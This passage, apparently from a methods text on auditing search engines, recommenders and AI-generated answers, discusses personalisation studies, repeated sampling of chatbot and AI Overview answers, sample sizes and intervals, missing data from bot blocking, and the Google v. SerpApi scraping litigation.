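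Robertson and colleagues describe personalisation as relatively low. It was 19.3% higher for people logged in to Google than for those logged out. It was highest for searches that started from "republican", "moderate" and "China". Pages for Google's second autocomplete suggestion were 26.7% more personalised than pages for its first. Participants' political party made no significant difference.

The extension never ran two incognito sessions side by side, so the study has no noise floor, and the 19.3% may understate the difference in personalisation. Suppose the average difference in results was 0.20 for logged-out users and 0.24 for logged-in users, and noise accounted for 0.10 of each. The logged-in users' results would then be 40% more personalised, although the raw figures differ by only 20%. Logged-in users may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the login.

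The significance tests make the findings look more certain than they are. Their test statistics run into the millions, which is impossible with 187 people, so the tests must have counted every query as an independent observation. This matters most for changes over time. Personalisation was 37.6% higher on 20 January (inauguration day, although the study describes it as the day after) than on 17 February. But the researchers recruited a new group of 14 to 46 people for each date, so some of the change may come from differences between the groups.

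### Why most people can get a "unique" page

DuckDuckGo ran a similar test and drew a much more alarming conclusion in *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"* (2018). At 9 pm Eastern time on 24 June 2018, 87 volunteers across the United States searched Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations", first in private mode while logged out, and then in normal mode.

DuckDuckGo counted a page as unique if no other participant got the same links, news box and video box in the same order. It counted unique pages for the 76 participants on desktop computers, after replacing all local links with a placeholder. It also counted how many changes, such as replacing a website or swapping two neighbouring results, it would take to turn one list of ordinary results into another.

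| Query | Unique pages, private mode | Unique pages, normal mode | Changes between one user's two pages | Changes between two users' private pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 68% | 59% | 1.03 | 2.89 |
| Immigration | 57% | 63% | 1.38 | 3.28 |
| Vaccinations | 92% | 92% | 2.23 | 4.97 |

DuckDuckGo concluded that private mode offers almost no protection, because Google can still recognise people by their IP address or browser fingerprint. That is possible, but these numbers have a simpler explanation. Each user's two pages went to the same home and device, and probably came from the same data centre. Pages sent to different users differed in all these respects, so their contents would differ more even if Google could not tell who was searching.

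DuckDuckGo's study lacked the controls needed to tell whether the volunteers' profiles caused the differences between their private-mode pages. Nobody repeated a search in the same mode, so we don't know how much the results would have varied by chance. Searches from new computers with no history, placed in different homes, would have shown how much pages vary when Google can't recognise the user. If those pages had differed as much as the volunteers' private-mode pages did, there would be no reason to attribute the differences to the volunteers' profiles.

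Southern, in *Google Refutes DuckDuckGo's Claims of Creating a "Filter Bubble"*, reported that a Google spokesperson called the study flawed because it treated every difference as personalisation and did not control effectively for time and location. According to Bach (2018), in *Google's 'Filter Bubble' Can Manipulate Your Search Results, Study Suggests*, Google also pointed to its data centres and said it does not use signed-in search history to personalise incognito searches.

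The criticism of the controls is fair. Volunteers who type six searches by hand can't synchronise them to the second, and using a placeholder for local websites didn't remove any effect of location on the order of national ones. But Google gave no figures of its own, and its definition of personalisation excludes location. DuckDuckGo competes with Google, so it also had a commercial interest in its conclusion, but it published its data and code, so others can check the counts.

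Even with perfect controls, the share of unique pages would be a poor measure of personalisation. If a page has eight small details, such as the order of two neighbouring links, and each varies independently at random between two equally common versions, there are 256 possible pages. Among 76 people, the chance that nobody else has a given person's page is $(255/256)^{75}$, or 75%. Among 1,000 people, it is 2%. The search engine behaves the same way in both cases, and no page depends on who is searching.

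In DuckDuckGo's own data, a page could count as different because of a small change, such as the order of sources in a box. For "immigration", 68 of the 76 participants had the same three sources in the video box (Today, MSNBC and NBC News), but 42 had Today first and 26 had MSNBC first. For "gun control", 69 participants had exactly the same news box.

A much larger German study makes the same point with full links. *What did you see* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) analysed results from a browser plug-in that volunteers installed before the federal election of September 2017. While the browser was open, the plug-in searched Google every four hours for the names of 16 parties and leading politicians. People installed it 4,384 times, and after cleaning, the data on ordinary Google searches covered 1,705 users.

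For the party name "CDU", only 0.6% of pairs of users got the same set of links, even ignoring the order. But the average pair shared 5.4 of about 9 links. Many of the unshared links were to websites of local party branches, and excluding these reduced the average number of unshared links from 3.6 to 1.8. For the names of politicians, pairs shared 7.2 to 8.1 of about 9 links on average. An auditor could truthfully report either that almost no two users got the same results for "CDU" or that, on average, two users shared most of their results. The number of shared links is much more informative than the percentage of pairs with identical sets.

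Krafft and colleagues call the unshared links the "scope for personalisation" because noise may account for some of them. They had no control pairs either. They removed results lists that were mostly in other languages, which excluded some of the users whom Google treated most differently. One user in Kaiserslautern who remained in the data often got Russian Wikipedia pages, while others in the same city got only German results.

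The plug-in even affected what it was measuring, as its automatic searches visibly raised Google's public statistics for some of the less famous names. Auditors who send many queries about an obscure subject should check for this effect, because popularity can influence search results.

### What Google shows and what people choose

A fixed list of queries allows clean comparisons, but people normally choose their own. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, used a browser extension to save the Google pages participants saw during their ordinary searches. The study covered 276 people around the 2018 US elections and 459 in 2020. The version published in 2023 had samples of 275 and 418, according to Northeastern University.

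The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which websites they visited, including those they reached without Google. They scored each news site from −1 to 1 by whether Democrats or Republicans shared it more on Twitter. The table gives the gap in average scores between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown by Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
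| Followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited overall | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Strong partisans differed much less in what Google showed them than in what they chose to read. Differences in their queries and in characteristics such as age largely explained the gap in what Google showed them.

Unreliable news was also rare on Google's pages. In 2020, 0.72% of the pages that the average participant saw contained at least one link to an unreliable news site, so the share of individual links that led to such sites must have been lower still. Unreliable news made up 1.86% of the average participant's overall news visits, and 12% of participants made 90% of all visits to it.

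These findings agree with an audit from the same period that used artificial users. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* found that Google favoured sites a user had visited before, but not sites that matched the user's politics. The data from real users support the result about politics but can't confirm the one about visited sites, because the extension did not run the same queries in a clean browser.

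The results suggest that auditors can use clean browsers to estimate the political leaning of Google's results pages reasonably well if they run the queries people really type. Recordings of ordinary searches are one way to learn what those queries are and how common each one is. But a results page shows only what people could have clicked on. If an unreliable site appears on 1% of pages, an auditor can't conclude that it receives 1% of people's attention, since a small group may seek it out and most others ignore it.

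### Bots that replay a real person's history

Comparing a clean session with a real user's session is less useful on a feed. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) instead gave their bots the histories of real people, to separate the influence of YouTube's recommendations from the user's own choices.

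Earlier audits in which bots blindly followed recommendations found that YouTube offered politically biased videos, while records of real users' viewing showed no general increase in radical viewing over time. But the viewing records do not show what YouTube offered those users, and the bots sometimes watched more extreme videos than any real user does.

The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans. Nielsen, a market research company, recorded their desktop browsing from October 2021 to December 2022. The researchers cut the viewing records into sequences of 120 videos and chose 125 sequences, 32 from mostly centrist viewers and 93 from viewers of far-right channels. Only about 1% of the sequences with any news viewing were heavy in far-right videos, so a random sample of 125 would have contained one or two such sequences.

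In early 2023, four bots with logged-in accounts replayed each sequence:

1. All four watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them.
2. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three stopped following the person and chose 60 videos from YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the home page.

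The team repeated this two or three times for most people. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that continued the person's own history. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mainly determine what they watch, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect.

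The comparison between groups supports a narrower conclusion, that heavy far-right viewers would have watched more moderate videos if they had followed these three rules. Their real histories already include YouTube's influence. If a viewer always picks the most partisan of the 30 videos in the sidebar, a bot that clicks at random will rarely pick the same one. Her choice will then be attributed to preference, although she could make it only because YouTube offered the video. The experiment is strong evidence that YouTube doesn't push passive viewers towards extremes, but much weaker evidence about how much the recommender helps people who are looking for extreme videos.

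The regression that the researchers cite as confirmation is also hard to interpret. Its main figure is an intercept, which normally describes a user who watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos in the first phase. It would represent the average user only if the researchers had centred the other variables, and they do not mention doing so.

In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist person had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of the new videos, but a few were still on the home page after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long instead of 30, the home page adapted more slowly, but the sidebar did not. An auditor who trains accounts with 30 videos may therefore get a realistic sidebar but an unrealistic home page.

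The team's preliminary tests also covered two shortcuts that Chandio and colleagues had examined. Recommendations matched the watched videos to a different degree in logged-out browsers than in logged-in accounts, whereas Chandio and colleagues had detected no difference. Clearing an account's history seemed to work, because the recommendations no longer included previously watched topics.

Replaying a history does not reproduce it exactly. The bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, and for ten minutes at most, so they went through several months of viewing in two or three days. The replay also left out viewing on phones, which the panel did not record, and the real account's older history, since every sequence started from an empty account.

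### Donated data from phones

A browser extension can't record what people see in an app. For TikTok, researchers instead ask users to request their data from the company and share it with them, a method called data donation. The 347 volunteers in Vombatkere and colleagues' study provided their viewing records this way.

Auditors can also learn from donated records how people behave. *AutoLike* (2025) describes an earlier study by Zannettou and colleagues that used data from 347 TikTok donors to measure how often people like videos and how much of each video they watch. Auditors could use such figures to make their sockpuppets' habits more realistic.

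Even so, recent studies use sockpuppets as a substitute for users. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* compared what users see with what researchers can retrieve through the platforms' official interfaces. It used two sockpuppets to record what users see, one on TikTok before the 2024 US election and one on Instagram before the 2025 German election. If deleted or restricted posts are more common in some people's feeds than in others', two accounts can't show how much researchers miss on average. A few dozen donated histories would give a better idea of how much this varies between users.

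Donated data also have gaps. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) lists the kinds of TikTok data available from donations and from the company's research interface. Only donations include where a video was created and whether it carries a paid-partnership label. Neither source includes how TikTok moderated a video or what characteristics its software detected in it, so researchers often can't tell why a donor received a particular video.

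Sockpuppets are better suited to questions about the algorithm itself. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) argues that automated accounts let researchers study an algorithm's baseline without the influence of users' activity. Morosini and colleagues add that auditors who recruit people can't test how a platform treats kinds of users missing from their sample.

### Who takes part

Volunteers differ from other users, sometimes in ways that are easy to measure. In the 2018 study of private windows, participants had an average age of 32, and 22% had a positive opinion of Trump, when his national approval rating was about 42%. Suppose, for illustration, that a source appears on 60% of his supporters' pages and 40% of other people's. The estimate from this sample would be 44% instead of the correct 48%. Weighting the results to match national opinion of Trump would fix this error.

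Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody has measured. The 2020 survey behind the study of ordinary searches had quotas for race, gender and age, but participants then chose whether to install the extension. People who agree to install it may worry less about privacy, and so may keep more cookies and history. The German volunteers came largely through the news site Spiegel Online and the project's other partners, so they were probably more interested in politics than most people.

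People may also search differently when they know that researchers are watching. The 2018 and 2020 extensions could help test this, because they collected some browsing history from before they were installed. If a participant's visits to sensitive sites fell sharply on the day she installed the extension, her recorded searches would be a poor guide to her normal ones.

Privacy limits what researchers can share. Krafft and colleagues could publish their results pages because every volunteer ran the same 16 harmless queries. People's own searches may reveal illnesses, debts or the names of their relatives, even without the user's name attached. Companies such as Nielsen decide who can use their commercial panels. Other teams therefore often can't check a study of real users as easily as they can rerun a sockpuppet study.

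An auditor can reduce these problems by using volunteers only to correct a larger anonymous sample. Each volunteer runs the audit's queries in a normal browser and a clean one at the same time, and the auditor calculates the difference in the quantity she is measuring. Suppose news sites make up 40% of results for her anonymous identities. Among 100 volunteers, the share averages 3 percentage points higher in the normal browser than in the clean one, and this difference has a standard deviation of 10 points across volunteers. The standard error of the average difference is 1 point, so her corrected estimate is 43%, give or take about 2 points.

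This calculation doesn't need a noise floor, because random noise raises the share of news as often as it lowers it. The volunteers also don't have to be as representative as those in an ordinary survey. Their histories must change the share of news by about as much as other people's do, but the share itself can differ. The volunteers run only the auditor's queries, so she can publish the results without revealing their private searches.

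## Repeated sampling of answers written by language models

Google often places an AI Overview, a short answer written by a language model, above its search results. Many people also ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini directly. Both kinds of answer can change considerably within minutes, even when the same identity repeats the question.

### Why the answer changes

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely word. One different word near the start can change the rest of the answer.

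Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, but answers can still vary for other reasons. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes a test that repeated yes-or-no questions after five minutes and after 24 hours. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, Google's AI Overview first answered no, which is correct, and then yes in both repeats. At temperature zero, the answer changed within five minutes for 9% of questions on an OpenAI model with optional web search, 15% on Gemini and 27% on Sonar, a model from the AI search company Perplexity. At the default temperature, the figures were 18%, 20% and 27%.

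One remaining cause is the web search that many of these systems run before they write. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), they compose new searches for every answer, so they may find different pages each time. ChatGPT also may search in one run and not in another. In the repeated runs of *Don't Measure Once*, 57.8% of its answers cited no source. Answers can differ even when the search and sources are the same. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) compared the lists in ChatGPT answers that shared both and found an average rank-biased overlap of 0.82, where 1 means identical lists.

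Caching, which means storing an answer and serving it again, can make repeated answers identical. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) repeated health queries in 12 countries through a commercial search service and often found identical answers within a country. Caching by Google or by the service could explain this. If an answer is stored for an hour, 40 searches in that hour amount to one observation, so an auditor has to spread the searches over many hours.

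The overview may also fail to appear. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that when a query was repeated on a later day, either both searches showed an overview or neither did 95.92% of the time. But only 13.7% of all searches in the study showed one, so most of this agreement comes from queries that never show one. If overviews were equally common among the repeated queries, about a quarter of the pairs with an overview in either search had one in only one of the two. Google's policy also affects whether an overview appears. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), the share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1% in 2024 to over 66% in 2025, while users in France got no AI Overviews.

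### Estimating how often an answer appears

An auditor of such a system has to estimate a distribution of answers. She reports how often a claim, source or recommendation appears, with an interval. Suppose 40 fresh identities each ask the same question once, and 12 of the answers cite a certain source. The estimate is $\hat p = 12/40$, or 30%. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

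$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $n=40$ and $z=1.96$, it runs from 18% to 45%. Narrowing it to about 5 points either side would take some 320 runs.

She also has to choose whether to divide by all searches or only by those that showed an AI Overview. If 10 of the 40 searches showed no overview, the source appeared in 30% of searches, which describes what users encounter, but in 40% of overviews, which describes how Google writes them.

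Marketing studies often compare two sources' shares of citations. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) gives an example in which one website received 9.5% of an engine's citations (interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and another received 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). He correctly concludes that the gap may be noise. But checking whether intervals overlap is not a reliable test, because they can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. Bootstrapping the difference itself is better.

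*Don't Measure Once* recommends seven or eight runs per question, which is probably too few. Its margin of error for how often an answer mentions a brand falls from 15.8 points with seven runs to 12.1 with eight. If the runs were independent, it would fall only to about 14.8. The faster drop would make sense if the researchers drew the seven or eight runs without replacement from the same ten, because the error would then reach zero at ten runs however unstable the engine is. For a source with a true rate of 30%, it takes 21 runs to bring the standard error down to 10 points.

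Finding the most common first recommendation can take many runs. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions without logging in, repeating each question 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States. Two answers to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. When the two most frequent first items were at least 40 percentage points apart, eight runs were almost always enough to identify the more common one. When they were at most 10 points apart, eight runs were enough 51% of the time and 25 runs 60% of the time. If one item comes first in 35% of answers and another in 30%, an auditor needs about 1,000 runs to be confident which is more common, so it is better to report both percentages.

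For a claim about a whole topic, adding questions improves precision more than adding runs of each question. Suppose a source's citation rate averages 30% and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 400 runs in total, asking 10 questions 40 times each gives a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, while asking 200 questions twice each gives 2.5. An auditor who wants to follow changes over time needs at least two runs of each question on each occasion. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026) points out that one run per occasion cannot separate noise from real change.

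### Chemtrails and 15-minute cities

An Australian research group studied how the wording of a query affects Google's answers about conspiracy theories, beginning with chemtrails, the belief that the trails behind aircraft are part of a programme to alter the weather or climate. The researchers based their queries on believers' posts in open forums (Kasianenko, Gardam and colleagues, 2025, *Searching for the Truth?*). They also drew on Google Trends, websites that promote the theory and Instagram groups, according to a conference report (Bruns, 2025, *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations*). They wrote general and conspiratorial queries, some short and some conversational, and repeatedly collected Google's first page of results for each.

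The results grouped by theme rather than by the attitude in the query, so believers and sceptics who asked about the same aspect of the theory would usually see very similar links. Most sources were reputable. AI Overviews did not appear for every query, and when they did, they usually did not explicitly contradict the theory.

The group then added 15-minute cities, an urban planning model that some people believe is a plot to monitor and control residents. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, reports results from one week in January 2026. Queries with conspiratorial wording produced notably different overviews, especially when the queries used lesser-known narratives, as in "15 minute city segregation". Most overviews for such queries rejected the conspiracy theory, but often did little more than call it misinformation. For 15-minute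 cities, 12.5% of overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

The article does not report how many overviews this percentage is based on. Five out of 40 would give a confidence interval from 5% to 26%, and 50 out of 400 would give 10% to 16%. Even those intervals are too narrow if many of the overviews came from repeated runs of the same query. The article also does not report the number of repetitions or a similarity score, so readers can't compare the effect of wording with the ordinary variation between runs.

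Trivial edits to a query also change overviews. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of edits such as changing "what is" to "what's". The rank-biased overlap between the overviews' sources was 0.49 after an edit, compared with 0.69 for two runs of the same query. For ranked results, the overlap was 0.74 after an edit and 0.86 for two runs of the same query. An auditor who studies conspiratorial wording therefore needs neutral rewordings as a control, and should keep the subject constant, since adding "segregation" to a query introduces a new subject as well as an attitude.

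### How consistent the answers are

The table gives the average Jaccard index between two runs of the same query. Besides the studies already named, it includes *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of product advice.

| Study | What it compared | Ranked results | AI Overviews | Gemini | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | Links | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.46 | – | – |
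| *Don't Measure Once* | Sources, within 24 hours | – | – | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Source domains, about two hours apart | – | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.26 | – |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Recommended products | – | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.18 | – |
| Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | Items listed in the answer | – | – | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Only Grossman and colleagues measured ranked results and generated answers side by side, and the ranked results were more consistent. Some of the low figures are partly due to short lists. In the product audit, ChatGPT and Gemini showed a median of three domains per answer, and replacing one of three domains lowers the index to 0.5.

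The two studies that compared the contents of answers disagree about whether ChatGPT's answers differ more from another engine's than from each other. In the product audit, two ChatGPT answers had about as few products in common as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overview. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that switching engines changed the list more than asking again in 94% of comparisons. They merged different names for the same item, while the product audit counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Counting one product as two pushes every overlap towards zero and can hide real differences between engines.

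Testing only popular subjects may make answers seem more reproducible than they are. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that results were considerably less reproducible for small communities than for large ones.

Over a few days, differences between answers seem to come more from randomness than from real change. In *Don't Measure Once*, sources overlapped about as much between consecutive days (0.34 to 0.42, depending on the subject) as within 24 hours (0.32 to 0.43). Over longer periods, the systems themselves change. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, the overlap after about two months was 45% for ranked results but only 18% for AI Overviews.

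Auditors can't avoid these problems by using APIs. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the public website and, within a third of a second, to the matching API. On average, the website and API answers shared 12.0% of their domains for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini, a smaller overlap than between two runs on the same website. The website and API may have used different models, but auditors still can't assume that API answers are what users see.

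### Separating randomness from personalisation

The evidence on personalisation is mixed. Grossman and colleagues compared AI Overviews from one author's signed-in browser with overviews from an automated service. The two sets differed no more than two automated runs did, but a test of one person's account is weak evidence about other people's.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to enter the same questions into their own accounts. One question was about which five companies the user might like. Tesla appeared in 93% of answers obtained through the API, which had no information about the user, and in 35% of the answers real users received. Personalisation may explain much of this gap, but the users were on the website while the comparison runs used the API. Each user also asked each question only once.

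One run per user can't separate personalisation from randomness. Suppose a source appears in 30% of users' answers. Every user might have a 30% chance of seeing it, or 30% of users might always see it and the rest never. If each user asks twice, the source appears both times for 9% of users in the first case and for 30% in the second. In general, let $p_i$ be user $i$'s chance of seeing the source and $\bar p$ the average chance. If the runs are independent, then

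$$\text{share who see it twice}=\bar p^2+\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$$

Subtracting $\bar p^2$ leaves the variance between users. This variance includes the effects of location and language, so an auditor needs a further comparison to isolate the effect of a chatbot's memory.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes chatbot memory as a store of information from past conversations that the system uses in later answers. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that ChatGPT made over 95% of 7,051 memory updates without a request from the user. An auditor's own test questions could therefore enter the memory and affect later answers, even in a new chat. Unlike the similar carry-over effect in search, this one will not go away after an 11-minute wait.

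To measure the effect of memory, an auditor can have each volunteer ask the question twice with memory on and twice with it off, in random order and in a new chat each time. She should also stop the test chats from adding to the memory, or restore it between runs. Custom instructions, which users write to tell the chatbot about themselves, have to stay the same throughout.

Because answers vary randomly, an audit needs many volunteers and chats to measure the effect of memory. For a source that appears in about 30% of answers, an audit with 100 volunteers and 400 chats could estimate the average effect to within about 9 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 320 volunteers.

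Even without personalisation, auditing generated answers takes more runs than auditing ranked lists. According to figures from Grossman and colleagues, a link has roughly an 88% chance of reappearing in the next run of ranked results, 80% in an AI Overview and 63% in Gemini. Estimating rates like these to within 5 percentage points takes about 170 runs for ranked results, 250 for AI Overviews and 360 for Gemini. The difference is larger for queries with very stable rankings. A link that appears on 95% of pages needs only about 75 runs, compared with 320 for the source in the example of 12 citations in 40 answers.

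## Blocking, missing data and the law

Blocking can disrupt an audit that needs hundreds of runs. Platforms try to detect automated visitors, partly because spammers and fraudsters use tools similar to those auditors use. If a platform takes a visitor for a bot, it may return an error message, a challenge such as a CAPTCHA, or a page that looks normal but differs from what a person would see. Errors and challenges leave gaps in the data, while altered pages make it inaccurate.

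### How Google and TikTok screen visitors

Since January 2025, Google's search engine has worked only in browsers that run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. A Google spokesperson quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Confirmed* said this helps protect the service from bots and spam. Fewer than 0.1% of searches come from people who disable JavaScript, according to a Google figure in Daring Fireball's *Google Search, More Machine Now Than Man, Begins Requiring JavaScript* (2025). But a simple script that downloads a page without running its code now gets only a request to turn JavaScript on, so auditors have to run a full browser for each query, which is slower and costs more.

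In the same month Google launched SearchGuard, an anti-bot system. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) explains that SearchGuard sends a challenge to browsers it does not recognise and blocks those that do not return the right information. A person's browser answers without the person noticing. An anonymous identity is unrecognised by design, so Google probably challenges it more often than it challenges a long-standing user. An audit that compares fresh identities with trained ones may therefore lose more pages from the fresh ones.

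In September 2025 Google also stopped letting visitors request 100 results at once, so an auditor who wants the top 100 now needs ten requests. If each request fails 2% of the time, independently of the others, she gets the complete list 82% of the time. Google's official alternative, the Custom Search API, takes no new customers and shuts down on 1 January 2027, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

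To audit social media, auditors first need accounts. KInIT's *Hidden struggles of auditing social platforms* describes the problem on TikTok, where creating an account requires a smartphone. Using real phones is expensive and hard to scale up. Simulated phones are unreliable, and platforms look for them because scammers use them. Even a working account can be shadow-banned, meaning that the platform hides its posts and activity from other users without telling the account's owner. If likes had no effect on such an account's feed, an auditor could not be sure that the platform had counted them.

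Failed accounts can bias a study as much as failed pages. In the audit of X that changed one attribute at a time, about a quarter of the accounts failed verification. If accounts with one kind of name or location failed more often, the remaining accounts would no longer be comparable across groups. Auditors should report failures separately for each group.

### What missing pages can hide

Failed queries are rarely a random sample of all queries. A platform may challenge addresses from some regions more than others, or refuse more requests at busy hours. If it limits how many queries an address can send, and every identity works through the list in the same order, the last queries on the list will have the most gaps. Randomising the order for each identity spreads these gaps across the list but does not remove them.

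Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a certain source appears in search results. She sends 1,000 queries from two cities, but 15% of the pages never arrive (these numbers are invented).

| | City A | City B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries sent | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Pages missing | 25 (5%) | 125 (25%) | 150 (15%) |
| Received pages with the source | 285 of 475 (60%) | 55 of 375 (15%) | 340 of 850 (40%) |
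| Possible share if all pages had arrived | 57–62% | 11–36% | 34–49% |

The last row follows from a simple formula. Let $r$ be the share of queries that return a page, $\hat p$ the source's share of the received pages and $m$ its share of the missing ones. The share in all pages is then

$$p = r\hat p + (1-r)\,m$$

The auditor doesn't know $m$, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives a range of 34% to 49%. Economists call these limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. The range is always as wide as the missing share, so more queries won't narrow it if the failure rate stays the same. Sampling error widens the range to about 31% to 52% if the queries are independent.

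The separate figures for each city are more useful than the total. Whatever the missing pages contain, the source appeared more often in City A, because its highest possible share in City B, 36%, is below its lowest possible share in City A. The simple average of 40% gives City B too little weight because fewer of its pages arrived. Weighting the cities equally gives 37%, which is correct if the failures within each city were random.

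Missing pages can more easily change the result of a comparison. If one search engine shows the source on 40% of the pages collected and another on 30%, and 15% of pages are missing from each, the possible ranges are 34% to 49% and 25.5% to 40.5%. These ranges overlap, so the second engine could be the one that shows the source more often. With much higher failure rates, an auditor can conclude almost nothing without further assumptions. In the October 2020 collection where only 30% of Chrome browsers saved a page of Google's main results, the bounds for Chrome would have been 70 percentage points apart.

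Retrying the failed queries later can narrow the range. Suppose 60 of the 150 load the next day and 15 of them contain the source. The auditor has now found it on 355 of 910 pages, and the bounds shrink to 35.5% and 44.5%. She should also repeat some of the queries that worked the first time, to check whether the results changed overnight. She should publish the failure rate of the first attempts too, because if a script retries each query until the page loads and records only the final outcome, its log will show no failures.

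Pages that the platform has altered for suspected bots are harder to deal with, because nothing marks them as altered. If up to 5% of the received pages were altered, the source's true share of all received pages could be up to 5 percentage points higher or lower than the measured share. But the auditor can't work out that 5% limit from her own data.

### Platforms that recognise the auditor

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) formalises the worst case of this problem, in which the platform alters its answers on purpose. An auditor tests through a single interface whether the platform meets a fairness threshold. The platform knows her queries and what she will calculate from the answers. It answers with its real system if that system passes the test, and otherwise with a different model that does. The auditor sees a passing score either way,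 so she cannot tell from any analysis of the answers whether other users get the system she tested.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions while it lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. A search engine could similarly recognise an auditor's identities and show them different results, so she needs a second source that the platform does not associate with her. Volunteers can run her queries at home in clean browser windows while her own identities search from the same cities.

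Such a check detects large differences more easily than small ones. If a source appears on 40% of the auditor's pages and 45% of the volunteers', the auditor needs about 1,500 independent pages in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Finding a gap would not prove that the platform targets auditors, because serving simpler pages to all suspected bots would also produce one.

The argument also assumes that the platform knows the question, which conflicts with the advice to write down the method in advance. An auditor can resolve this by depositing a dated plan with an archive that keeps it closed until data collection ends.

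### Google v. SerpApi

Google has also gone to court against automated searching. On 19 December 2025 it sued SerpApi, a Texas company of about 42 people that sends automated searches to Google and sells the results. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), accused SerpApi of getting around security measures that protect other people's copyrighted content in the search results.

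Google brought both claims under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that forbids breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work. Damages range from $200 to $2,500 for each act. If a court counted every query as a separate act, the damages for an audit of 10,000 queries would be at least $2 million.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the suit on 20 July 2026. As PPC Land reports, she ruled that SearchGuard does not control access to a copyrighted work when a results page contains no copyrighted content, and she dismissed that part of the case for good. For pages that do contain such content, such as a licensed photograph in the information box beside the results, Google had not shown that SearchGuard operated with the copyright owners' authority. The judge let Google try again on that part.

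Google filed a new complaint in August that named four sources of permission, including its licence from the discussion site Reddit and its own privacy policy. According to Novaknown, the judge rejected all four on 9 November. She gave Google until 30 November to amend the complaint again. Schwartz (2026) explains in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the dismissal would otherwise become final.

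Schwartz stresses that the judge did not rule that scraping is lawful. The judge found that Google had adequately alleged that SerpApi circumvented SearchGuard, though nobody has proved it. The two orders cover only the allegations in Google's complaints, and only under the DMCA. They leave open whether an auditor breaks a contract by ignoring Google's terms of service.

A federal court in New York reached the opposite result in a similar case, in which Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity over Reddit posts they obtained from Google's results pages. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the court let most of the DMCA claims proceed. The court accepted that SearchGuard can count as an access control even though any human visitor can read the same page, and that copyright can protect excerpts of several sentences. It distinguished the first California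 order because Reddit, unlike Google, had described the terms of its agreements.

The New York court found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented SearchGuard through SerpApi's tool, because Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries. Some audits of AI Overviews have also used search results bought from a commercial service, and a university that buys results the same way as Perplexity might face the same argument. However, neither case involved academic research, and neither ruling binds other courts.

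### Terms of service and criminal law

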